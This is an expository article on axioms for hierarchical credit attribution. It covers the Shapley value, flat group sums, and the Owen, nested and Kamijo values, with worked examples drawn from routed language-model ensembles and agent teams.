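# Axioms for hierarchical attribution: efficiency, symmetry, monotonicity and the loss of Shapley additivity

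## Credit on a tree and the Shapley axioms

Hierarchical attribution divides credit for a result among the parts of a system arranged as a tree, so that groups get a score as well as single components. The mathematics comes mostly from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who work together might divide what they earn. Its best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which machine-learning researchers now use to score the inputs of a model, the examples in a training set or the agents in a team. Shapley's rule treats the components as a flat list. There are several alternative rules for trees, and some of them give up additivity, the property that Shapley's theorem relies on most.

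The credit problem arises in systems like the one described in *BOHM* (Armstrong, 2026), which arranges eighteen language models in three tiers, from strong to weak, with three subgroups per tier and two models per subgroup. When a coding problem arrives, a router at the top picks a tier, a router inside that tier picks a subgroup, and a last router picks one of the two models to attempt the problem. Armstrong ran the system on 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which the individual models' pass rates range from 6.8% to 80.0%. Someone who maintains such a system will want to know how much of its success belongs to the strong tier and how much to a particular model inside that tier, and the two answers should be consistent.

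A tree starts at a root (here, the whole system) and branches until it reaches single components, which are its leaves. A group is any node above the leaves, together with everything below it. A cut is a set of nodes that meets every path from root to leaf exactly once, so it covers every component exactly once. The three tiers form a cut, as do the 18 models, or a mix such as the six strong models plus the other two tiers. Even this small tree has 730 cuts. A subgroup can appear whole or as its two models, which gives 2 options. A tier can appear whole or as any combination of its three subgroups' options, which gives $1+2^3=9$. The system can appear whole or as any combination of its three tiers' options, which gives $1+9^3=730$.

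Most attribution rules start from what the system would achieve with some of its components missing. Here $N$ is the set of all components and $n$ is their number. A game is a function $v$ that gives, for each subset $S$ of $N$, the value $v(S)$ the system achieves when only the components in $S$ are present, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. The marginal contribution of component $i$ to a set $S$ that does not contain it is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the change in value when $i$ joins.

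*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents in this form. There, $v(C)$ is the team's average score, over tasks and the models' randomness, when only the agents in $C$ take part. The paper also shows that credit depends on what it means for an agent to be "present". Deleting the orchestrator, the agent that hands out subtasks, can stop the whole team from running, and a common workaround gives such a team a value of zero. Swapping the orchestrator's underlying model for another keeps the team running, but that is a different game and leads to different credit. The axioms take $v$ as given, and whether $v$ was the right thing to measure is a separate question.

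Two games with three components are enough to distinguish most of the competing rules. In both, components 1 and 2 form group $A$, and component 3 alone forms group $B$. Game P has value 1 when components 1 and 3 are both present, with or without component 2, and 0 otherwise. Game Q has value 1 only when all three are present. For example, component 1 could be a model that writes code, component 2 a second writer whose work is needed only in Q, and component 3 a model that tests the code.

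### Four axioms

An attribution rule $\varphi$ takes a game $v$ and returns a number $\varphi_i(v)$ for each component $i$. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, try a simple rule that scores each component by the average of $v$ over all sets containing it. On Game P, this rule gives 1/2 each to components 1 and 3, and 1/4 to component 2, which contributes nothing. The scores sum to 1.25, but the system produced only 1. Axioms exclude rules like this by specifying what an acceptable rule must do, and four of them are standard.

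- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the whole system, $\sum_{i\in N}\varphi_i(v)=v(N)$.
- Symmetry: interchangeable components get equal scores. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every set $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\varphi_i(v)=\varphi_j(v)$.
- Null player: a component that never changes anything gets nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\varphi_i(v)=0$.
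- Additivity: the score in the sum of two games is the sum of the scores, $\varphi_i(v+w)=\varphi_i(v)+\varphi_i(w)$, where $(v+w)(S)=v(S)+w(S)$.

Authors name the axioms differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring a model's inputs, also calls efficiency "completeness". It states the last axiom as linearity, which adds that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant. Shapley's own list had three axioms, according to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because one of them covered both efficiency and the null-player axiom. A set is a carrier if the components outside it never affect the result, and Shapley required the members of any carrier to share exactly what the carrier earns. If the carrier is all of $N$, this is efficiency. The requirement also gives a null player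 zero, because leaving that player out of the carrier doesn't change what the carrier earns.

Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom each concern one game at a time, and most people will accept them as plainly fair. Additivity, however, ties the scores in one game to the scores in others. The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* motivates it with adventurers who share a dragon's gold. If they had fought two battles, dividing each haul separately should give each adventurer the same total as dividing the combined haul. This argument is persuasive when the result is actually a sum, as a benchmark score is a sum over problems. It is less obviously compelling when the sum is only a mathematical construction, but Shapley's theorem requires additivity in those cases too.

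### The formula

Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. The Shapley value of component $i$ is a weighted sum of its marginal contributions:

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the components arriving one at a time, in random order, each collecting whatever value it adds on arrival. Write $\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)$ for the components that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Then the same number is

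$$\varphi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi))\bigr],$$

with the sum running over all $n!$ orders. The two expressions agree by counting. For a given set $S$ to be exactly what precedes $i$, the members of $S$ must come first, in any of $|S|!$ arrangements, then $i$, then everyone else in any of $(n-|S|-1)!$ arrangements. The product of those two numbers, divided by $n!$, is the weight.

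Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The weight on a coalition $S$ is $1/\bigl(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\bigr)$, so every size of $S$ is equally likely, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. With 18 models, a model's performance on its own has a weight of 1/18 in its score. If every set were equally likely regardless of size, that weight would be 1/131,072, and the rule would be the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency. In Game Q it gives each component 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the result unassigned.

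For Games P and Q there are six arrival orders, and in each order a single component collects the whole payment.

| Arrival order | Who completes Game P | Who completes Game Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value is therefore $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ in P and $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3)$ in Q. The game P + Q has value 1 when components 1 and 3 are present without 2, and value 2 when all three are present. Its Shapley value is $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$.

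### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The Shapley value satisfies the axioms because it averages each player's marginal contributions over all arrival orders. In any single order the marginal contributions telescope from $v(\emptyset)=0$ to $v(N)$, so they sum to $v(N)$, and so do their averages. If $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order gives $j$ the marginal contribution $i$ had, so their averages over all orders are equal. A null player contributes zero in every order, so its value is zero. The marginal contributions in $v+w$ are the sums of those in $v$ and $w$, so the Shapley values add too.

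Uniqueness takes more work to prove. The argument here follows Gevaert and Saeys, except that it needs only additivity, without the scaling half of linearity.

The building blocks are games that pay only when a fixed set is complete. For a nonempty set $T$, let $u_T(S)=1$ if $S$ contains all of $T$, and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call these unanimity games. Game P is $u_{\{1,3\}}$ and Game Q is $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$. Every game is a weighted sum of them,

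$$v=\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}c_T\,u_T,$$

and finding the weights is a matter of working upwards from the smallest sets. For a single component, $c_{\{i\}}=v(\{i\})$. For a larger set, $c_T$ is whatever part of $v(T)$ the smaller sets inside $T$ have not already accounted for:

$$c_T=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T,\;R\neq\emptyset}c_R.$$

By construction, the weights of all the sets inside $S$ add up to $v(S)$, which is what the decomposition requires.

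For example, in the adventurers' game, Ren, Azel and Quinn each win nothing alone. Ren and Azel together win 900 gold pieces, Ren and Quinn 400, Azel and Quinn 600, and all three 1,000. The singles have weight 0 and the pairs have weights 900, 400 and 600. These weights sum to 1,900, so the full party gets weight $1{,}000-1{,}900=-900$.

Take one block, $c\,u_T$, and let $\varphi$ be any rule that satisfies the axioms. A component outside $T$ never changes the value, so it gets 0 by the null-player axiom. Any two components inside $T$ are interchangeable, because adding either one to a set that lacks both leaves the set incomplete, so they get the same score by symmetry. The scores sum to $c$ by efficiency, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$. This also holds for negative $c$.

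Everything so far has used three axioms, and they have settled the scores only on the blocks. Additivity does the rest. Since $v$ is a sum of blocks, the score in $v$ must be the sum of the scores in the blocks:

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

Nothing on the right-hand side is left to choose, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it is the only one. For the adventurers, Ren gets $450+200-300=350$, Azel gets $450+300-300=450$ and Quinn gets $200+300-300=200$. These are the same figures that *Cooperative Games* obtains by averaging over the six arrival orders.

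Without additivity, the first three axioms do not single out the Shapley value. They also allow the rule that splits $v(N)$ equally among all components that are not null players. This rule is efficient, gives null players nothing, and treats interchangeable components alike (if one of two interchangeable components is null, so is the other). It agrees with the Shapley value on every block. But no component is null in P + Q, so the rule gives each of them $2/3$, while the Shapley value gives $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$. Component 2 gets an equal share even though it is null in one of the two games being added. Uniqueness can also be proved with a monotonicity condition as a premise instead of additivity.

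The axioms play the same roles in Armstrong's 18-model system. For a single coding problem, Armstrong sets $v(S)=1$ if at least one model in $S$ solves it, and 0 otherwise. The models that solve the problem are interchangeable and the others are null, so if $k$ models solve it, each gets $1/k$. Additivity then extends this to the full benchmark of 880 problems, where a model's final score is the average of its scores on the separate problems. Additivity is a mild requirement here, and anyone proposing a rule without it would have to explain why scoring the benchmark in two halves changes the credit.

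The adventurers' game is a harder case for additivity. One of its blocks is a "battle" in which assembling the full party destroys 900 gold pieces, and no such battle took place. A sceptic might reply that a rule for real systems need not account for imaginary ones. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) considerably limits this objection by showing that, to pin down the Shapley value of one game $v$, the axioms need to hold only on the subgames of $v$, in which some components are permanently switched off, and on the games formed by adding and subtracting these subgames. The sceptic can therefore ignore every other system, but anyone who finds the subtractions artificial still has grounds to reject additivity.

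### What a tree adds

"Efficiency" has two meanings, and the difference matters on trees. For a rule on games, it means that the scores sum to $v(N)$, so their total shows the size of the result. For a rule that reports shares, it means that they sum to 1. Armstrong's method, which reads credit from the routers' own weights, is efficient in the second sense because each router's weights sum to 1, so the leaf scores do too. After 880 problems, the strong, middle and weak tiers held 66.7%, 20.5% and 12.8% of the credit. The shares would total 100% even if every model had failed every problem. When $v(N)$ is not zero, dividing by it turns scores into shares, so $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$ in P + Q becomes $(5/12,\,1/6,\,5/12)$. Recovering the scores from the shares requires knowing $v(N)$.

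A tree also brings a requirement that a flat list does not have, called refinement consistency. The score of each group $g$ must equal the sum of the scores of its children $h_1,\dots,h_k$. Otherwise, a reader who opens up a group would find more or less credit inside than the group had.

A rule is consistent exactly when every cut has the same total. If the rule is consistent, replacing a group by its children leaves the total unchanged, and repeated replacements turn the cut containing only the root into any other cut. Conversely, if every cut has the same total, then so do two cuts that differ only in that one lists $g$ and the other lists its children, so the score of $g$ must equal the sum of its children's scores.

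None of Shapley's four axioms involves groups, so none guarantees that a group's credit equals the sum of its members' credits. The Shapley values of the leaves can therefore disagree with those of the group game, in which whole groups are the players. They agree in Game P, where group $A$ gets 1/2 in the group game and its members get $1/2+0$. Game Q is identical at the level of groups, so $A$ again gets 1/2, but its members get $1/3+1/3=2/3$. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because symmetry requires equal credit for Q's three interchangeable leaves and also for its two interchangeable groups, and $A$ contains two of the three leaves.

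Three approaches restore consistency. The first computes the flat Shapley value, which is the Shapley value of the leaves ignoring the tree, and gives each group the sum of its members' scores. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) define a group's total this way in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. The second divides credit among the groups and then within them, as in the nested Shapley value. Its two-level form is the Owen value, which Lu and colleagues list as one option for teams of agents that fall into modules. The third, Armstrong's method, gives each node a path product, which is the product of the local shares on the path from the root to that node. According to Armstrong, this method satisfies efficiency and symmetry but not additivity.

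## The case for scoring every leaf and adding up

The flat approach needs no new theory. Each group $g$ gets the total of its leaves' ordinary Shapley values:

$$\Phi_g(v)=\sum_{i\in g}\varphi_i(v).$$

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proposes this sum for models with very many inputs, such as gene measurements, that are easier to understand in groups. The group scores add up to the whole as long as every input is in exactly one group, which is true for every cut of a tree.

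All four of Shapley's axioms hold at the leaves because the leaf scores are Shapley values. Refinement consistency holds because each leaf under $g$ lies under exactly one of $g$'s children, so adding leaf by leaf or child by child gives the same total. The null-player and additivity axioms also carry over to groups, since a group of null players scores zero and a group's score in $v+w$ is the sum of its scores in $v$ and $w$. Symmetry does not carry over to groups, which is the subject of most of the dispute about this approach.

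The formula for $\varphi_i$ does not involve groups, so redrawing the tree never changes a leaf's score. Someone who has scored 18 models by strength can regroup them by vendor just by adding up the same scores differently. In the group game, scores can change with the grouping. In Game Q, component 3 gets 1/2 when components 1 and 2 form a group. If components 2 and 3 form the group instead, they split 1/2 between them and component 1 gets the other 1/2. The flat score of each component is 1/3 either way. This stability is valuable when the grouping is a matter of taste, as it often is. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, find no gold standard for grouping a model's inputs and suggest trying several groupings.

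A leaf's score also has a meaning outside the current tree. *Compositional RL* (2026), which studies language models that reason together, interprets a model's Shapley value as its expected usefulness across every coalition it might be part of. That is worth knowing about a component that people will reuse elsewhere.

### What additivity buys

Most of the results that people want to explain are averages. Suppose a system faces $m$ problems, $v_q$ is the game for problem $q$, and $\bar v$ is their average. The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, so

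$$\varphi_i(\bar v)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m}\varphi_i(v_q).$$

If half of a team's tasks are like Game P and half are like Game Q, its scores are $(5/12,\,1/6,\,5/12)$. If three quarters of the tasks later turn out to be like Q, the scores become $(3/8,\,1/4,\,3/8)$, and nobody has to run the team again. Similarly, the per-problem scores in Armstrong's *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) would give the credit on only the hard problems or only the recent ones.

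Someone who only wants the global scores can also use the equation to estimate them directly from $\bar v$, without solving the separate problems. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) likewise argues that averaging the scores of individual predictions gives a result similar to SAGE, its global Shapley measure, but takes more computation because every prediction has to be explained.

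An average can mislead, though. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explained one prediction of a bike-rental model by comparing it with many reference inputs, each of which defines its own game. The hour of the day looked unimportant because its positive and negative scores cancelled, leaving an average of about 3 rentals, against 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons. Additivity makes the average correct as the attribution of the average game, but the spread of the scores is still worth checking.

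The other main use is in ensembles. A random forest predicts by averaging its trees' predictions, so one would expect its attributions to be the average of theirs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where this seems to fail. It adds two functions, $y^2$ and $x$, at the input $x=y=5$, and handles an absent feature by averaging over data in which $x=5$ and $y=5$ occur only together. When $y$ is the only player in the game for $y^2$, it scores 22.5. It is not a player in the game for $x$, so one would expect it to score 22.5 in the sum, but it scores 13.25.

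The discrepancy comes from changing the set of players. If both features play in both games, $x$ receives half of the credit for $y^2$, because in these data knowing $x$ reveals $y$. Then $y$ scores 11.25 in the first game and 2 in the second, for a total of 13.25. So additivity holds, but averaging attributions across an ensemble requires the same components and the same treatment of absence for every member. The quantity being attributed must also be an average over the members, as a forest's prediction is, but its accuracy generally isn't the average accuracy of its trees.

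### The gap between a group's sum and its own Shapley value

A group's sum can differ from its own Shapley value, as it does in Game Q, and P + Q inherits the difference.

| Game | Flat leaf scores | Group $A$, summed | Group $A$ in the group game |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q | $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3)$ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| P + Q | $(5/6,\,1/3,\,5/6)$ | 7/6 | 1 |

Unanimity games show where the gap comes from. Suppose the required set $T$ in $u_T$ has members in $m(T)$ different groups. The flat value gives each member $1/|T|$, so $A$ collects $|T\cap A|/|T|$. In the group game all $m(T)$ groups are necessary, so $A$ gets $1/m(T)$. Since any game is a weighted sum of these, with weights $c_T$, the gap for $A$ is

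$$\Phi_A(v)-\varphi_A(v^{\text{groups}})=\sum_{T\cap A\neq\emptyset}c_T\left(\frac{|T\cap A|}{|T|}-\frac{1}{m(T)}\right).$$

A set $T$ that lies inside one group contributes nothing to the gap. Neither does a set with equally many members in every group it touches, which is why P has no gap. Game Q needs two components from $A$ and one from $B$, so its gap is $2/3-1/2=1/6$.

Jullum and colleagues prove a special case for predictive models: the two scores agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They also simulated models with ten inputs. When they added products of inputs from different groups to a linear model, the two scores still agreed for independent inputs but diverged as correlation grew. The agreement follows from the formula, because each product involves one input from each of two groups. With a more curved model,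 they found large differences even for independent inputs. This is puzzling because the model's terms still involved at most two inputs each, so the formula gives a gap of exactly zero. The difference must come from something other than the two definitions, perhaps error in the expectations, which they estimated from 1,000 samples.

Jullum and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer the sum of leaf scores, because it takes longer to compute and is not in general a proper Shapley value for the groups. The second point is true. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that the group game's Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms when the groups are the players. But the same is true of the flat value when the leaves are the players, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer either.

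A result in *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) narrows the disagreement to one number for anyone who accepts three axioms. The paper merges one group of $c$ players into a single player, leaves everyone else separate, and takes the merged player's Shapley value. (In Q this is the same as the group game, because $B$ has only one member.) This value and the summed value share three axioms: linearity, no effect from adding a null player to a group, and a balance condition on how much two outsiders affect each other's contribution to the group. A fourth axiom fixes the group's score when all $n$ players are indispensable. Setting that score to $1/(n-c+1)$ yields the merged value, and setting it to $c/n$ yields the summed value.

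The critic defends $1/(n-c+1)$ by arguing that a group acting as a unit is one participant, however many members it has. Flores and colleagues compare this to a bill that needs every vote to pass, where all parties are equally powerful regardless of their seats. Summing the leaf scores also rewards developers for splitting their work. If the developers of $A$ divide theirs into $k$ indispensable components while $B$ remains one, $A$'s total is $k/(k+1)$. With nine components it reaches 90%, even though the system is no better than before.

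A defender of the sum will reply that the three components in Q are interchangeable, so any difference between their scores would have to come from the labels on the tree. If each scores 1/3, $A$'s total must be 2/3 to be consistent. Lowering $A$ to 1/2 means cutting components 1 and 2 to 1/4 each, as the Owen value does, while component 3 gets twice as much for an identical contribution. On this view, $A$ is just a name for two components and gets the credit for both, so the splitting objection is really about what counts as a component. This reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it accepts that the leaves must be meaningful units before their scores are added.

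Suppose all six strong models and one middle-tier model can solve a problem from Armstrong's benchmark, so that any one of the seven is enough. The flat scores are 1/7 each, which gives the strong tier 6/7. In the group game either tier suffices, so each gets 1/2. Someone deciding which individual models to keep should care that six of the seven solvers are in the strong tier, but if only whole tiers can be switched on or off, 1/2 is the better score because 6/7 depends on partial tiers that will never run.

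### What it costs

With $n$ leaves, an exact calculation can require the value of all $2^n$ coalitions. For 18 models that is 262,144 coalitions, compared with 8 for a group game between three tiers. Running every nonempty coalition on Armstrong's 880 problems would take about 231 million attempts. Armstrong assumed that a coalition succeeds whenever one of its members can solve the problem, and so needed only 15,840 attempts, one for each model on each problem.

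That shortcut does not work when the components interact. In a second experiment, Armstrong let a driver model choose from five tools and ran all 31 nonempty menus of those tools, because the driver might choose badly. With one driver, the tool Qwen3-32B scored −0.09 on LiveCodeBench, meaning that adding it to a menu made the results worse on average. No one could have calculated this from the tools' separate pass rates and the assumption that one capable tool is enough.

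Exact methods can avoid some of the computation. *HiveMind* (2025) uses the workflow of a team of agents to rule out coalitions that can't produce any output, sets their value to zero, and stores agents' outputs for reuse. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids training a model for each coalition by reconstructing them all from $n$ trained models, but an exact answer still requires $2^n$ evaluations.

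Larger systems are usually scored by sampling random arrival orders and averaging each leaf's marginal contributions over them. One order takes at most $n$ evaluations and yields a contribution for every leaf. If repeated runs of a coalition give the same value, the contributions in each order sum to $v(N)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly even when the individual scores are imprecise. With $r$ orders, a 95% confidence interval for a leaf's score is about $\pm1.96\,s/\sqrt r$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that leaf's contributions. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

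Suppose all 18 models are indispensable, so each has a true score of 1/18, or 0.056. Sampling a thousand orders takes at most 18,000 evaluations and gives an interval of about ±0.014 for a single model, a quarter of its score. For a tier of six, the score is 0.333 and the interval is ±0.029, less than a tenth of the score. Accurate scores for the groups may therefore need far fewer sampled orders than accurate scores for the leaves. Jullum and colleagues warn that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of features to keep the accuracy acceptable. That is too pessimistic for this method if the marginal contributions stay within fixed bounds, although small scores do get harder to tell apart as $n$ grows.

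Liu and colleagues sample coalitions instead of orders and estimate a group's total directly. They can reuse the same sampled values for any other group, so changing the tree requires no new runs. Their formula for the estimation error becomes reliable once the number of sampled coalitions is around $n$ times a power of $\log n$, which is far below $2^n$.

Removing each component separately from the full system takes fewer evaluations, only $n+1$. Lu and colleagues found that this method used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that run many coalitions, and that it often ranked agents similarly. It did much worse on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, where two of the agents had the same role. Removing either one changed little, so both looked nearly worthless, whereas the Shapley value also counts what each contributes when the other is absent. Single removals also fail efficiency.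 In Game Q they give every component a score of 1, for a total of 3.

Sampling reduces the number of coalitions, but evaluating them still requires running the system with components missing. Removing one component can require several changes to the system. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes agents that bid for tasks, judge one another's bids and contribute to a shared memory, and its Shapley calculation removes an agent from all of these roles.

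An alternative to removing the component is to have a language model predict what would have happened without it. When Lu and colleagues tested this on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, it used about a fifth of the tokens of real removal. The predictions disagreed with the actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the reduced team failed. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of the smaller GPT-5-mini did not help.

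## The case for sharing among groups first, then within them

The flat Shapley value averages over all arrival orders, including those in which component 3 arrives between components 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 only ever run together, those orders describe a system that will never exist. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed leaving them out. The Owen value averages a component's marginal contributions over only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

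In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) apply the rule to banks' forecasts of credit losses. When this year's forecast differs from last year's, an analyst can swap in the new inputs one at a time and record how much the forecast changes at each step, but each input's measured effect depends on the order of the swaps. Mei and Lin sort the inputs into groups such as loan data, economic scenarios and models, and average over all the orders that finish one group before starting the next.

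With groups $A=\{1,2\}$ and $B=\{3\}$, four of the six arrival orders qualify.

| Arrival order | Who completes Game P | Who completes Game Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Owen value is therefore $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$ in P and $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ in Q. The excluded orders are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. In P, the credit goes to component 3 in one of them and component 1 in the other, so excluding both leaves the values unchanged. In Q, the credit goes to a member of $A$ in both, so excluding them lowers $A$'s total from 4/6 to 2/4, which is what $A$ gets in the group game.

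Grouping can also raise the members' scores. If Ren and Azel form a group in the adventurers' game, Quinn can only arrive first, adding nothing, or last, adding $1{,}000-900=100$. Quinn's score drops from 200 to 50, while Ren's rises from 350 to 425 and Azel's from 450 to 525. Quinn added the most when arriving second and joining just one of the others, and the grouping rules out those orders.

### Two ways to calculate it

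Let the groups be $G_1,\dots,G_m$, let $i$ belong to $G_k$, and write $G_H$ for all the components of the groups in a set $H$. Then

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v)=\sum_{H\not\ni k}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|G_k|-|S|-1)!}{|G_k|!}\,\bigl[v(G_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(G_H\cup S)\bigr].$$

The first fraction is the chance that exactly the groups in $H$ arrive before $i$'s group. The second is the chance that exactly the members in $S$ arrive before $i$ within that group.

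The same numbers come from using the Shapley value twice, first among groups and then within one. The second use needs an inner game, played by the members of $G_k$, which specifies what each subset $S$ of them is worth. Owen's choice was the Shapley value that group $k$ would get in the group game if only the members in $S$ turned up:

$$w_k(S)=\sum_{H\not\ni k}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(G_H\cup S)-v(G_H)\bigr].$$

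The Owen value of $i$ is its Shapley value in $w_k$. Subtracting $w_k(S)$ from $w_k(S\cup\{i\})$ cancels the $v(G_H)$ terms and leaves a weighted sum of $v(G_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(G_H\cup S)$. Averaging this sum over $S$ with the Shapley weights inside $G_k$ gives the formula above.

In Game Q, neither member of $A$ produces any value with only component 3, so $w_A(\{1\})=w_A(\{2\})=0$ and $w_A(\{1,2\})=1/2$, which is split equally between the two members. In Game P, component 1 is worth 1/2 with or without component 2, so it receives the full 1/2.

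The inner game assumes that members outside $S$ are absent. *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2010) cites a result of Hart and Kurz that the final scores are the same if those members stay in the game, either as individuals or as a new group. In Q, keeping component 2 as an individual raises $w_A(\{1\})$ from 0 to 1/3, and keeping component 1 does the same for $w_A(\{2\})$, but each member still gets 1/4.

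### Deeper trees

*A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Winter, 1989) extended the rule to any number of levels. An order qualifies only if the members of every group, at every level, arrive consecutively. Shuffling the children of each node independently and then reading the leaves from left to right produces such an order. The nested Shapley value averages the marginal contributions over all these orders. It reduces to the Owen value when there is one level of groups, and to the flat Shapley value when there are none.

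Armstrong's tree of three tiers, each with three two-model subgroups, allows $3!\times(3!)^3\times(2!)^9=663{,}552$ of the roughly $6.4\times10^{15}$ possible orders of 18 models. When a model joins, each of the other two tiers is either wholly present or wholly absent, as is each of the other two subgroups in its own tier, and its partner may or may not be present. The model's score therefore depends on its marginal contributions to $4\times4\times2=32$ sets, compared with 131,072 for the flat value. The model's performance on its own has a weight of $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=1/18$, the same as in the flat value, so the two rules differ only in how they weight larger sets.

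### Why the axioms hold

The Shapley value's proofs of efficiency and the null-player axiom apply unchanged to the nested value, because the nested value is still an average over complete arrival orders.

Additivity also carries over, because the tree alone determines which orders qualify, and all qualifying orders have equal weight in every game. The scores in P + Q are $(3/4,\,1/4,\,1)$, the sum of the scores in P and Q. The weights multiply down the tree, as the factor $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12$ shows, but they come from counting orders, not from the game's values.

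Suppose that $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable and have the same parent. Swapping them turns one admissible order into another, so the argument for the Shapley value's symmetry still works within groups. When $i$ and $j$ are in different groups, the swap can break up a block, which is why components 1 and 3 can score differently in Q even though they are interchangeable.

Refinement consistency follows from comparing the full tree with one in which only a group $g$ is collapsed into a single player. The members of $g$ arrive one after another in every admissible order, so their marginal contributions telescope to the change in $v$ when all of $g$ arrives. Each order of the collapsed tree corresponds to the same number of full orders, one for each admissible arrangement of $g$'s members. The members' scores therefore sum to what $g$ would score as a single player, and the same is true for each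 of $g$'s children. The total for $g$ is thus the same whether the tree stops at $g$ or continues below it, and for a top-level group it is the Shapley value in the group game.

*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) uses this property to explain why average body mass index differs between British and American men. One group contains a single switch, which replaces the predictive model fitted to one population with the model fitted to the other. The other contains a switch for each type of gut bacteria whose abundance differs. The split between the two groups depends on only four values of $v$: those for neither group, each group alone and both together. Recording the bacteria in finer categories would therefore leave the split unchanged if the models' predictions stayed the same.

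Symmetry between groups follows from collapsing each group at a given level into a leaf. Two interchangeable groups with the same parent become two interchangeable leaves with the same parent, so they receive equal totals by the swapping argument.

Owen proved that no other rule satisfies these axioms for two levels. The argument resembles the one for the Shapley value. In the unanimity game $u_T$, symmetry between groups gives each of the $m(T)$ groups with members in $T$ a total of $1/m(T)$. Within a group $G$, the members of $T$ are interchangeable and everyone else is null, so each member of $T$ gets $1/\bigl(m(T)\,|T\cap G|\bigr)$. In Game Q this is $1/(2\times2)$ each for components 1 and 2, and $1/(2\times1)$ for component 3. Additivity then extends the result to every game.

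Sets of axioms other than Owen's also characterize the Owen value. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (Shan, He and Zhou, 2025) cites a dozen papers that give such characterizations, and *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom* (Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, 2005) gives one that does not assume additivity.

### An additive rule that pays null players

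Sharing among groups first does not by itself determine how to share within them. Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2009, proposed a different second step. Each member first receives its Shapley value in the game that the group plays alone, with all outsiders absent. The group's surplus, which is its Shapley value in the group game minus what it can earn alone, is then split equally:

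$$\psi_i(v)=\mathrm{Sh}_i(G_k,v)+\frac{\mathrm{Sh}_k(\text{group game})-v(G_k)}{|G_k|}.$$

In Game P, group $A$ earns nothing alone and gets 1/2 in the group game, so its members receive 1/4 each, even though component 2 contributes nothing. Game Q has the same values as Game P within $A$ and at the group level, so the rule again gives $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$. The rule is still additive because each term in its formula is additive. For P + Q, it gives $(1/2,\,1/2,\,1)$.

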